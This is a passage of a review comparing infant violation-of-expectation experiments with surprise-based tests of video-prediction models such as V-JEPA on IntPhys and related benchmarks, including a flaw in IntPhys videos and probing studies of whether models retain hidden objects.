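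Baillargeon and the psychologist Richard Aslin criticised the new experiments for habituating infants to an impossible event. Baillargeon thought this would confuse infants, while Aslin thought it instead tested whether a few minutes of exposure could outweigh months of experience with ordinary objects. Bogartz and colleagues answered that Aslin was assuming what they disputed, that infants notice the violation at all. They also asked why an impossible event should confuse infants at the start of an experiment but only surprise them at the end.

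Baillargeon's youngest infants provide a further test of the familiarity explanation. If it were right, slow habituators should have preferred the 180-degree turn, because they had presumably not finished taking in the screen's motion, and fast habituators should have preferred the new one. Margoni and colleagues point out that the fast habituators instead looked longer at the 180-degree turn, while the slow ones had no reliable preference. However, in the experiment with the box, the fast habituators had also watched the screen for less time during habituation, an average of 181 seconds compared with 255 for the slow habituators, so it is possible, though less likely, that the fast ones had taken in less.

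Neither control rules out an explanation that Meltzoff and Moore proposed in 1998. In the impossible event, the screen ends up flat on the spot where infants have repeatedly seen the box. An infant who remembers the box in that spot will notice that it is missing, even without having thought that it still existed while hidden. In the controls, the box was either in view all along or never there, so nothing went missing. Bogartz and colleagues found this explanation compatible with their approach but incomplete, because it does not explain why the number of familiarisation trials had such a large effect.

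### Other events and other controls

Researchers have since used many other events, some of which leave less room for familiarity as an explanation. Margoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Needham and Baillargeon that had no habituation. A gloved hand released a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed where it was. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when the box stayed in mid-air. When the hand kept hold of the box in both positions, the difference disappeared. The infants had seen neither event before the test, so they could not have been looking longer to finish taking in a familiar one.

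In a 1987 experiment by Baillargeon and Graber, five-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short rabbit would pass below the window, but a tall one should have appeared in it. Neither appeared in the window, and infants looked longer at the event with the tall rabbit. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which suggested that one rabbit could stop behind the screen while another came out at the far side. These infants looked equally at both events.

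Bogartz and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation for the rabbit result, in which infants followed the rabbit's face and noticed only the strip of screen at that height. That strip included the new window for the tall rabbit but not for the short one. Margoni and colleagues find this implausible because the window was about seven times larger than the rabbit's face, and infants who noticed it on one trial would have to overlook it on the next. The explanation also does not easily account for the effect of showing two rabbits.

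The psychologist Marshall Haith raised the broader worry that, because many of these events look nothing like everyday life, infants may feel only a vague unease at them without knowing what is wrong. But Margoni and colleagues point out that infants' reactions to the same odd event can depend on what they know about the objects. Six-month-olds looked longer when a box vanished from behind a screen if they had seen that the box could not move on its own, but not if they had seen it move by itself. General unease at a vanishing box would not produce that difference.

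### Whether to keep the method

Markus Paulus, a developmental psychologist in Munich, thinks the problem is more fundamental than a flaw in any one experiment. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (2022), he compares four ways of using looking time and examines what each requires a researcher to assume.

The simplest looking-time method is to show an infant two pictures side by side. If the infant looks longer at one, the infant can tell them apart. An experimenter who habituates an infant to one picture and then shows a different one must also assume something about memory. If the old and new pictures are shown together after habituation, familiarity complicates the result, because a preference for either picture can show that the infant tells them apart. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the researcher must further assume which features of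 a complicated scene the infant noticed, which ones seemed new, and that the infant looked longer because a broken rule was surprising.

Paulus accepts that control conditions help, but thinks such scenes have too many features for anyone to control them all. He concludes that infant psychologists should abandon the method.

Stahl and Kibbe, who defend the method's construct validity, disagree, and so do Margoni and colleagues. Margoni and colleagues accept that longer looking at an unexpected event is never enough evidence by itself. They want control conditions that keep the eye-catching feature but remove the violation, and others that change the situation so that the expectation should change too. They argue that the list of rival explanations is finite because an infant could plausibly process a scene in only so many ways. That answer is reasonable, but it relies heavily on each researcher's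 sense of what is plausible, which is what the two sides disagree about.

They also cite evidence that individual infants respond consistently. In a study by Perez and Feigenson, the infants who reacted most strongly at 11 months to an object passing through an obstacle also reacted most strongly at 17 months to an object hanging unsupported. Their reactions at 17 months predicted how curious about explanations their parents said they were at age three, but not how attracted they were to new things. Random noise would not produce these results, which are rare evidence of the method's predictive validity, although they may reflect a lasting interest in odd events more than knowledge of solidity.

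Results are harder to interpret when infants look longer at the expected event. Margoni and colleagues discuss experiments of this kind and tentatively suggest that the infants were watching a threatening character, avoiding a distressing scene or trying to work out two things at once. If researchers could explain any reversal this way after the fact, looking times would be poor evidence, so each suggestion needs its own experiment.

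### Pooling 76 studies

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, addressed the dispute on a larger scale by pooling 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They calculated two effects from the same experiments. The violation effect was how much longer infants looked at the first unexpected test event than at the first expected one. The visual novelty effect was how much longer they looked at the first expected test event, which looked new but broke no rule, than at the last trial before the test.

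Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events and 1.7 seconds longer at visually new ones. The standardised differences, which account for how much looking times vary, were 0.29 and 0.24. Both were reliably above zero but did not differ reliably from each other. In 62 of the 76 studies, infants looked longer at the unexpected event.

The effect of visual novelty was larger in studies that habituated infants than in studies with a fixed number of trials, and larger in infants who habituated faster. Neither factor predicted the effect of violation, which was smaller in older infants. This suggests that surprise is not only a response to how new a scene looks, because if it were, the same factors should have influenced both effects.

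This is a problem for the familiarity explanation as a general account of the method. If infants look longer at unexpected events because those events resemble a familiar one they have not fully habituated to, infants who habituate more thoroughly should show a smaller effect, but there was no sign of that. The effect was also about the same size whether or not the expected event looked newer than the unexpected one.

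Imprecise studies tended to report larger effects of violation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, but another statistical test found no publication bias. Correcting for possible bias reduced the effect to 0.17 by one method and 0.23 by another, both still above zero.

These averages do not settle the argument about the rotating screen. They combine studies of physical reasoning with studies of whether infants expect people and animated characters to pursue goals efficiently. The oldest published papers in the pool date from 2005, so it includes neither the 1985 experiment nor Baillargeon's 1987 studies. Kunin and colleagues found no difference between physical and psychological studies, but an average over both can show only that infants respond to violated expectations, not that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to stop a screen.

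### Pupils and the size of a surprise

Looking time is a crude measure, because an infant may keep looking out of surprise, interest or confusion. Some researchers therefore measure the size of infants' pupils, which widen with arousal and in dim light. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports that 18-month-olds' pupils responded when an event violated their expectations about a hidden object, but 10-month-olds' did not. An earlier pupil study by Sirois and Jackson also found no effect at 10 months.

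Because the method worked with older infants, the failure at 10 months is more informative. It is evidence against the idea that infants keep track of every hidden object automatically from early in the first year. But a test that works with older infants can be too demanding for younger ones. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants fail to react to something they could understand, including events that move too fast, too much new information at once and tiredness. Ten-month-olds already search for toys hidden under a cloth, so it would be odd to conclude from their pupil responses that they have no object permanence at all.

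Margoni and colleagues also warn against treating the size of a reaction as a measure of knowledge. If infants look ten seconds longer at one violation and five seconds longer at another, the first did not necessarily surprise them twice as much. With so few trials per infant, the method can only indicate whether infants have a particular expectation. Adding trials may not help, because repetition can make infants process events less carefully. Researchers can calculate a model's surprise score for thousands of videos without this problem, but they still have to find out which feature of each video raised the score.

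## IntPhys: measuring surprise in models that predict video

In *IntPhys 2019* (the year in the title is that of a later release), Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) turned violation of expectation into a test for machines. They reasoned that a model trained only on possible events should predict new possible events fairly well and impossible ones badly.

### Two films, four videos

Riochet and colleagues made their scenes with a game engine, the software that renders video games. In one scene, a screen rises until it hides whatever is on the floor, then falls again. They rendered the scene once with one object and once with two, cut both videos while the screen was up, and swapped the endings. This gave them two possible videos, in which the number of objects stays the same, and two impossible ones, in which one object becomes two or two become one.

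The two possible videos contain the same frames as the two impossible ones, in a different order, so a model cannot succeed by judging frames one at a time. If two objects are harder to predict than one, the added difficulty affects the possible and impossible videos equally.

IntPhys has three blocks of such videos. Block O1 tests object permanence, and in its impossible videos objects pop in or out of existence. Block O2 tests shape constancy, the principle that rigid objects keep their shape. Block O3 tests spatio-temporal continuity, the principle that objects move along unbroken paths. No block tests solidity, though later papers sometimes describe the blocks differently. For example, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) calls O2 continuity and O3 solidity.

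Within each block, the scenes vary in the number of objects (one, two or three), their movement (standing still or moving past one or two screens), and whether the violation happens in plain view or behind a screen. In the scenes with two screens, an object may vanish and then return, so comparing the first and last frames does not reveal the violation. Each block has 3,600 test videos.

Adults find the test hard. Riochet and colleagues recruited 540 people online and asked each to rate the plausibility of 40 videos. When the violation was in plain view, the error rate was 18% for permanence, 22% for shape and 28% for continuity. When a screen hid it, the rates rose to 30%, 30% and 47%. Guessing gives 50%, so people did little better than chance at detecting that a hidden object had jumped.

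The first machine results were worse. Riochet and colleagues tried training networks to predict pixels, but the networks could not produce convincing motion, so they switched to predicting a rough map of which parts of the picture were object, screen and background. Their better network, which predicted about two seconds ahead, had an error rate of 7% on object permanence when the violation was visible and 52%, about chance, when a screen hid it.

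### Calculating surprise

To calculate a surprise score, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give the model a few frames of context, have it predict the next few, and measure the gap between the prediction and what the video showed:

S<sub>t</sub> = ‖ predicted<sub>t</sub> − observed<sub>t</sub> ‖<sub>1</sub>

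Both terms are long lists of numbers. They may be pixel values or features, which are numbers that a network computes from the frames and that can capture things like shape and motion. The double bars with a 1 mean adding up the sizes of all the differences. The researchers then move two frames along and repeat the calculation. To get one score for a whole video of N such steps, they take either the average or the maximum:

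average surprise = (S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + … + S<sub>N</sub>) / N

maximum surprise = the largest S<sub>t</sub>

Here is an example with invented numbers. Videos A and B are a matched pair, while C comes from a different, more cluttered scene.

| Video | Ball in view | Screen rises | Ball hidden | Screen falls | Afterwards | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain room, ball still there (possible) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
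| B: plain room, ball gone (impossible) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| C: cluttered room, ball still there (possible) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

B scores higher than A by either rule, so choosing within the pair is easy. Judging a single video means comparing it with every other video. The average fails at this because C's clutter is hard to predict, which gives C a higher average than B. The maximum works, since any cut-off between 0.63 and 0.68 separates B from the two possible videos.

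The maximum has a weakness too, since it can miss a difference between two videos. Suppose the ball rolled into the room at the start of both A and B, and raised the first number to 0.75 in each because its entrance is hard to predict. Their maximums would be equal, though their averages would still differ by 0.03.

Riochet and colleagues report a relative and an absolute error rate. The relative error rate is the share of matched sets in which the impossible videos score as more plausible than the possible ones. The absolute error rate is the probability that a randomly chosen possible video scores as more surprising than a randomly chosen impossible one. Chance is 50% for both.

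### Models that keep track of objects

Several early systems divided the scene into objects before predicting anything. In *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) noted that even young children are surprised by impossible events involving objects they have never seen. They designed a model called ADEPT to have the same flexibility.

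ADEPT, as Smith and colleagues describe it, has two parts. The first finds the objects in each frame and records only coarse properties, treating everything except screens as an ellipsoid. The second holds many guesses about where the objects are. A physics engine moves each guess forward with some randomness, and the system keeps those that fit the next frame. If a ball goes behind a screen, the guesses still place it there, so almost none of them fit if the screen falls and the floor is empty. Smith and colleagues found that, on their own test videos, ADEPT picked out impossible scenes better than standard networks did, and often as well as people.

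This is good evidence that tracking objects is enough to pass such a test, but we can learn little from it about how anyone could learn object permanence, because the physics engine is built to keep objects in existence while they are hidden.

Later systems had less built in. In 2020, Riochet and three colleagues published one that learned to predict motion but received the outlines of objects. On matched IntPhys videos, its error rate was 12% for permanence, 21% for shape and 41% for continuity. PLATO, published by Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, also learned from videos with each object outlined. They found that its success depended on this division into objects. They tested it on their own videos, using a test that *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes as very similar to IntPhys in concepts and format.

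### Predicting features instead of pixels

Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA, a video predictor from Meta, to test whether a network needs a built-in division into objects. During training, V-JEPA receives a video with large blocks blanked out and predicts the features of the missing parts. A slowly updated copy of its own encoder produces the target features. Because V-JEPA predicts features rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact pattern of moving leaves.

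V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, another set of simulated videos, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real videos. The table gives its error rates on the IntPhys test set, whose answers are not public.

| Task and scoring rule | Permanence | Shape constancy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, matched videos, average surprise | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
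| V-JEPA, matched videos, maximum surprise | 4.4% | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| V-JEPA, single videos, average surprise | 38.3% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| V-JEPA, single videos, maximum surprise | 19.2% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| People, single videos | 24% | 26% | 38% |

The same network's results on the same videos range from almost perfect to not much better than guessing, depending on the task and the rule for scoring surprise. It matches people on single videos only when the score is the maximum surprise, and a smaller version of V-JEPA had an error rate of about 40% on that task under either rule.

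Other kinds of model did badly even on pairs. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models had to pick which of two videos was impossible. Gemini did not pick either video in 10 to 15% of cases, and Garrido and colleagues counted those as errors, so guessing in those cases would have raised its score by five to seven points.

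Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned feature space is enough for a model to acquire intuitive physics. They present this as a challenge to the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that people have innate or early-developing systems for reasoning about objects. They also found that a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right on every property.

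A model that predicts pixels can also do well on IntPhys. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested Cosmos, a video generator they class as a pixel predictor, and it got 85% of IntPhys pairs right. V-JEPA, which predicts features, had uneven success, and on GRASP it did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that this is because objects rarely interact in the training videos, or because a system may need to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

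### A flaw at the cut

The 98% result now looks much weaker. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues found a flaw in the original IntPhys videos. Every rendered film has faint random noise, one or two shades of grey out of 255. Because each impossible video joins the start of one film to the end of another, the noise changes abruptly at the cut. When a screen hides the violation, the noise changes seconds before the screen falls.

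To see how much this revealed, they wrote a simple detector that finds the frame at which two matched videos first differ and picks the video whose background changes more. The detector has no information about objects or motion, yet it chose correctly in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. Their own video model's prediction error also jumped at the cut, not when the screen fell.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues then repaired the videos by copying matching pixels from the possible video into the impossible one, so that only the physical event differed.

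| Model | Original IntPhys pairs | Repaired IntPhys pairs |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, gigantic | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| JEP-AV, large (their encoder for sight and sound) | 98.4% | 69.3% |
| AVJ-WM (their video model) | 99.4% | 70.8% |

They did not retest the first V-JEPA, so we don't know how far its 98% would fall. But every retested model that had scored above 90% on the original pairs lost about 28 to 31 points on the repaired ones, while the giant V-JEPA 2, which had scored only 64%, lost nothing. The comparison with people is also no longer fair, because few people would notice such faint noise. The huge version of V-JEPA 2 still scored well above chance on the repaired continuity pairs (83%) and permanence pairs (72%), but only about chance on shape constancy (53%).

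The flaw also bears on the claim about core knowledge, because a network that detects a change in noise without any innate idea of objects has not necessarily learned about objects. Judging by the repaired scores, feature predictors do seem to learn something about permanence and continuity from video, but far less reliably than they appeared to from the original scores.

### Real cups and longer absences

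InfLevel offers a partial check, because its videos are real. Luca Weihs, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues published it in 2022 to test continuity, solidity and gravity. The two videos in each pair look alike except for small differences in lighting. Bordes and colleagues report that the original tests, which used networks trained to recognise actions, found no evidence of understanding.

Feature predictors have done better on continuity, which in InfLevel closely resembles object permanence. A V-JEPA model averaged 72% in Garrido and colleagues' tests, compared with 53% for untrained networks. Villar-Corrales and colleagues measured 81% for V-JEPA 2.1, but the largest version of V-JEPA 2 scored only 45%. These results are better evidence of object permanence than the original IntPhys scores.

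Every model in both studies scored at chance on solidity and gravity. These pairs require memory of an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. Without that clip, nobody could know whether an object dropped into the cup should fall through. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup were intact. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks, so part of the improvement was unrelated to physics. In the relabelled gravity videos, the impossible event includes an object bouncing on a table, which is harder to predict whether or not it is possible.

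IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting and scenery. It keeps the sets of four and tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, the principle that objects keep their shape and structure. In one set, a silver ball rolling down a path has to change course if there is a brick in the way and keep going if there isn't. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away and back.

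Three people judged each video, after first watching ten physically possible ones. Their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set. V-JEPA 2 scored highest among the models, at 57.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.6%. GPT-4o and the first V-JEPA both scored 53.8%, and Cosmos scored 49.4%. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. On a separate set, where they ran the models only once, people scored 92.4% and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%.

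Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory is one reason for the failure. V-JEPA processes about three seconds of video at a time, so an object hidden for longer drops out of its input. But memory cannot be the whole explanation. Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained AVJ-WM on stretches of up to 64 seconds and showed that it uses events from well over ten seconds earlier. It still scored 49% on IntPhys 2, whose videos last about ten seconds.

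The best results since then come from language models. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores from an AI dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 77.4% on IntPhys 2 and Google's Gemini-4 Argon gets 74.6%. Both models judge videos one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two videos in a pair. In early 2025, feature predictors seemed to have a grasp of physics that language models lacked. Language models now score higher on IntPhys 2, though the best is still almost 20 points behind people.

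### Training on what children see

Video predictors may score poorly because they learn from the wrong videos. Internet clips are short, edited and filmed by adults, while infants watch the same rooms and toys for months. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

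The resulting model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of internet tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. A pixel predictor trained on SAYCam scored 53%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and propose adding records of movement and action.

Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because every model scored near chance and the results therefore don't show which training was better. Su and colleagues also point out that SAYCam contains far less video than a child sees. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, later scored well above chance, which complicates their proposal. But such models learn from enormous amounts of text as well as images, so this result does not show that visual data is enough.

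Their plots of surprise over time are more informative. For the pairs they examined, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly identical, whether or not the model had chosen correctly, so a tiny difference in the averages decided the answer. The differences in Garrido and colleagues' figures are also small. In IntPhys permanence pairs, the average surprise of the two videos differed by about 0.008, while a typical video scored about 0.57. A small difference can be reliable, but it can just as easily come from something like noise at a cut.

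### Adding sound

Villar-Corrales and colleagues also built IntPhys-X, a test that requires hearing as well as sight. The model gets a sound and chooses which of two videos comes from the same event, or gets a video and chooses between two sounds. For example, a video may show a drum struck twice, with recordings of two and three strikes to choose from. Other items depend on timing, size, material or the direction a sound comes from.

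On these items, the large JEP-AV encoder averaged 65.5% and Gemini-4 Argon 65.3%, while people averaged 94.8%. Some models receive few frames, which explains part of the gap. When people watched at two frames a second instead of five, their accuracy on the synthetic timing items fell from 93% to 72%.

AVJ-WM was the only model that chose its answers by prediction error, and its results were inconsistent. It got 88% of the timing items right with real recordings, the highest score of any model, but only 44% with computer-generated clips. The same rule about sight and sound applies to both, so it most likely did worse on the generated clips because they look different from its training videos.

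The hardest items are a shell game in which the model first learns which sound goes with which movement of three cups, then hears a series of sounds and chooses where the ball ends up. People got 84% right, and no model beat chance. Gemini-4 Argon scored 61% on an easier task, in which sounds move characters around a grid and counting the sounds is enough. With a hint that counting was enough, it scored 76%.

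### Is prediction error like an infant's surprise?

Infants look longer at events that merely seem new, and a video predictor's error likewise rises when an object enters the frame, even though nothing impossible has happened. Surprise scores therefore need controls, as looking times do.

To control for surprise caused by objects entering the scene in IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues try several context lengths at each starting frame and keep the lowest surprise. This filters out errors that disappear once the model has seen slightly more of the scene. Experimenters cannot do the same with an infant, who remembers earlier trials. V-JEPA does not learn during the test, so earlier videos do not affect its response to later ones and it never habituates.

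Forgetting affects results differently in infant experiments and in IntPhys. An infant who forgets a hidden box may still look longer at whichever movement is new. If a screen hides a ball for longer than the stretch of video a model can process, no frame with the ball is left in the input when the screen falls, and the model can only judge the ending by itself. Each ending appears in one possible and one impossible video in a set of four, so the model scores exactly at chance. Riochet and colleagues' first networks scored very close to chance, with error rates of 48 to 52%, whenever a screen hid the violation.

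Context length therefore matters a great deal, and Garrido and colleagues chose the length that gave the best score for each property. They argue that this measures whether the model has the necessary information. But infants' tests aren't adjusted this way, and picking the best of several settings after seeing the answers inflates scores. To check, they fixed the context at two frames for every test, and V-JEPA lost only a little accuracy. Scores on GRASP changed the most with context length, but the scores of untrained networks changed too, so some of the effect comes from the videos rather than from anything a model has learned.

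Grouping the videos differently also changes the result. With one fixed set of rules, V-JEPA 2.1 chose correctly in 95% of pairs of videos from the original IntPhys. Its score rose to 100% when Villar-Corrales and colleagues compared the two impossible videos in each set with the two possible ones, as Riochet and colleagues had done.

Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA and people tended to make errors on the same kinds of hidden event, which might suggest a common process. But the people were adults giving ratings, and the videos were the ones with the flawed cuts. Riochet and colleagues compared the method to unit testing, in which programmers check one part of a program at a time, and warned that it does not measure how well a system can use what it has learned.

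A surprise score also doesn't show whether a model has lost track of the ball or has kept track of it but predicts the next frames badly. To find out, researchers have to check whether the model's features still encode the ball while the screen is up.

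## Inside video models: what they keep of a hidden object and what they show

V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns the visible parts of a video into features, and a predictor, which uses those to fill in the features of the missing parts. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) took the released versions, without further training, and examined what the predictor fills in where a hidden ball should be.

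### One prediction and two videos

The experiment starts with an animated scene in which a ball travels along a row at constant speed, with up to four rectangles moving about above it. Partway through, the scene splits into two videos, one where the ball carries on and one where it vanishes. The videos are identical until the split and then differ only in the strip along which the ball was travelling.

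From the split onwards, the encoder receives everything except that strip, and the predictor has to fill it in. No screen appears in the picture. Separately, the encoder processes both complete videos, which gives one set of features for the strip with the ball and another for the strip without it. The test counts the ball as present if the predictor's features are closer to the first set, and as absent otherwise.

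The test gives one answer for every two frames (0.27 seconds), based only on the spot the ball should have reached by then. Xie and Alanwar ran it on 60 scenes that varied in ball size, number of rectangles and random details. They call the share of scenes where the answer is "present" the model's belief that the ball is there.

A yes-or-no answer hides how close the comparison was, so they also calculate a signed distance:

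e = (‖ prediction − absent ‖<sub>1</sub> − ‖ prediction − present ‖<sub>1</sub>) / ‖ present − absent ‖<sub>1</sub>

As in the surprise score, the double bars mean adding up the sizes of all the differences. The value of e is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the video with the ball, −1 if it exactly matches the video without the ball, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

Suppose there are only two features, with invented values of (4, 1) when the ball is present and (0, 1) when it is absent, and the predictor produces (1.9, 3). The prediction's distance from "absent" is 1.9 + 2 = 3.9, and its distance from "present" is 2.1 + 2 = 4.1. The two videos are 4 apart, so e = (3.9 − 4.1) / 4 = −0.05, and the test counts the ball as absent. If the first predicted feature were 2.1 instead of 1.9, e would be +0.05 and the ball would count as present. In both cases, the prediction is almost equally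 far from the two videos.

### How long the ball lasts

The table gives the percentage of scenes that came out as "present".

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, large V-JEPA 2 | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Moving ball, huge V-JEPA 2 | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Moving ball, giant V-JEPA 2 | 98 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| No ball at any point, huge V-JEPA 2 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
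| Stationary ball, huge V-JEPA 2 | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |

The huge version fell from 92% to zero in a single step, but this sudden drop came from a small change in e near the midpoint, from +0.014 to −0.030, as in the invented example. At the same moment in scenes that never contained a ball, e was −0.094, so some trace of the hidden ball remained. After half a second, the prediction lay 43% of the way from "absent" to "present", compared with 14% when there had never been a ball.

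Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that either the yes-or-no answer or the trace could be chosen as the measure of permanence. They put the answer first because that is what another system would get from the predictor's output. Munakata and colleagues described something similar in infants, a memory of a hidden object strong enough to affect where they look but too weak to guide a reach.

The huge version does better with a ball that stops before it disappears, but from half a second on it favours "present" in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible features, which involves no prediction, would score about 97%.

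*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) made a similar comparison with household videos. After a short clip, the model had to pick what came next from eleven stretches of the same video. The huge version of V-JEPA 2 was right 43.7% of the time. When Maheshwari bypassed the predictor and chose the stretch most like the clip, accuracy was 39.6%, so the predictor added only about four points. In the newer V-JEPA 2.1, the predictor added 29 points. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2.1, and their results may not apply to it.

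### What the rest of the picture does

During V-JEPA 2's training, the masks cover the same blocks in every frame and hide about 90% of the picture. The main test instead leaves almost everything except the strip visible, so the predictor can fill the strip with background based on what surrounds it at that moment.

To test this explanation, Xie and Alanwar hid a block of the picture ahead of the ball in every frame and let the ball roll into it. They also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, apart from the ball's approach. The huge version favoured "present" in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, but the large and giant versions still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. The huge version's result fits the explanation, but the other two results show that hiding the surroundings is not enough by itself.

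Another test suggests that the predictor relies on what is close by. Xie and Alanwar made the strip visible again in the last four frames, with the ball in it. A person who saw the ball before and after the gap would conclude that it had been there throughout. In the huge version, showing the ball again changed the answer only for the step right next to those frames, and only from 0% to 15% of scenes.

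Predicting features doesn't make these results unavoidable. When Xie and Alanwar trained the large version for another 16,000 steps on ordinary video, with masks that again covered a block in every frame, it kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. When they added masks that hid a region only from some point onwards, the model instead tended to leave the ball where it was last visible, as if it had stopped.

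### A ball in a box

Containers are harder because the hidden object can move with them. Xie and Alanwar animated an opaque box that closes over the ball and carries it along the row. They trained a linear probe to tell whether the closed box held a ball, using the encoder's features for the box. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from a network's features. It was right 91 to 100% of the time throughout the 3.5 seconds they tested.

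The predictor made little use of this information. Its output was closer to "present" in 5% of scenes when the box opened after half a second, and in none when it opened after two seconds. The encoder's probe, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in 2% of scenes at half a second and in none later. Yet a new probe trained on the predictor's output could almost always detect whether a ball had gone into the box. So the information reaches the output, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball at that spot.

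The encoder processes all the frames together, including those in which the ball goes into the box, so it does not have to retain information about the ball after those frames have dropped out of its input. It also did much worse with real hands. When a hand closed over a coin, a probe could barely determine from the encoder's features for the hand whether the coin was inside (56 to 59%).

Xie and Alanwar also tested Cosmos, which generates video by predicting each piece from the earlier ones. When a box holding a ball stayed still, Cosmos predicted a ball inside it. When the box moved, Cosmos apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, not in that particular box. It rated a ball as more likely than when the box had never held one, which alone would suggest memory, but it rated a ball about as likely when one had left the picture just as the box closed.

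### A higher IntPhys score without object permanence

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on animated scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. In the huge version, the belief that the ball was in the moving box rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and stayed at zero for a box that had never held a ball. The IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. Comparison with other kinds of training weakens the apparent evidence from these gains that IntPhys measures object permanence.

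| Training of the huge version's predictor | Belief that the ball is in a closed box | IntPhys, two frames of context | IntPhys, lowest surprise over several contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Ball in a box that opens | 1.00 | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Moving objects, no training on box contents | 0.30 at most | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Objects that never move | 0.30 at most | 93.8% | 90.6% |
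| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 0.30 at most | 88.7% | 91.0% |

Training without containers raised the IntPhys score as much as training with them, though the model still lost track of a ball in a closed box. Even training on scenes in which objects jumped at random raised the score by 4.5 points with two frames of context. Those scenes could not have taught the model that objects follow continuous paths, and Xie and Alanwar attribute that part of the gain to the predictor getting used to computer-generated scenes.

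The score also fails to reflect a large difference between two of the models. About a second after a moving ball disappeared, the model trained on moving objects favoured "present" in 88% of scenes, while the one trained on still objects did so in 18%. Yet with two frames of context, their IntPhys scores were only half a point apart. The ranking of the training types also depends on the scoring rule. Training on random jumps comes last under one rule and slightly ahead of training on still objects under the other.

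In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained both parts of the network on videos of real hands with a coin added. The network learned to distinguish a hand that had closed over the coin from one that had lost the coin before closing, including in a few videos of people it had not seen in training. But its IntPhys score fell to 27% in one training run and 31% in the other, well below chance.

These IntPhys scores come from the original videos, so some of the changes could reflect sensitivity to the noise that Villar-Corrales and colleagues found at the cut. Container training made no clear difference on IntPhys 2, where scores were 53 to 54% before it and 51 to 54% after.

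The belief measure also has problems. The same program drew the training and test scenes, so a perfect score is not surprising. With natural video in the background, belief was still 0.85 to 0.97. But when later frames showed that the strip was empty, the container-trained predictor kept filling in a ball for more than a second in most scenes. It may have learned to expect a ball whatever the evidence. Xie and Alanwar describe what the training added as a prior, not an understanding of containment.

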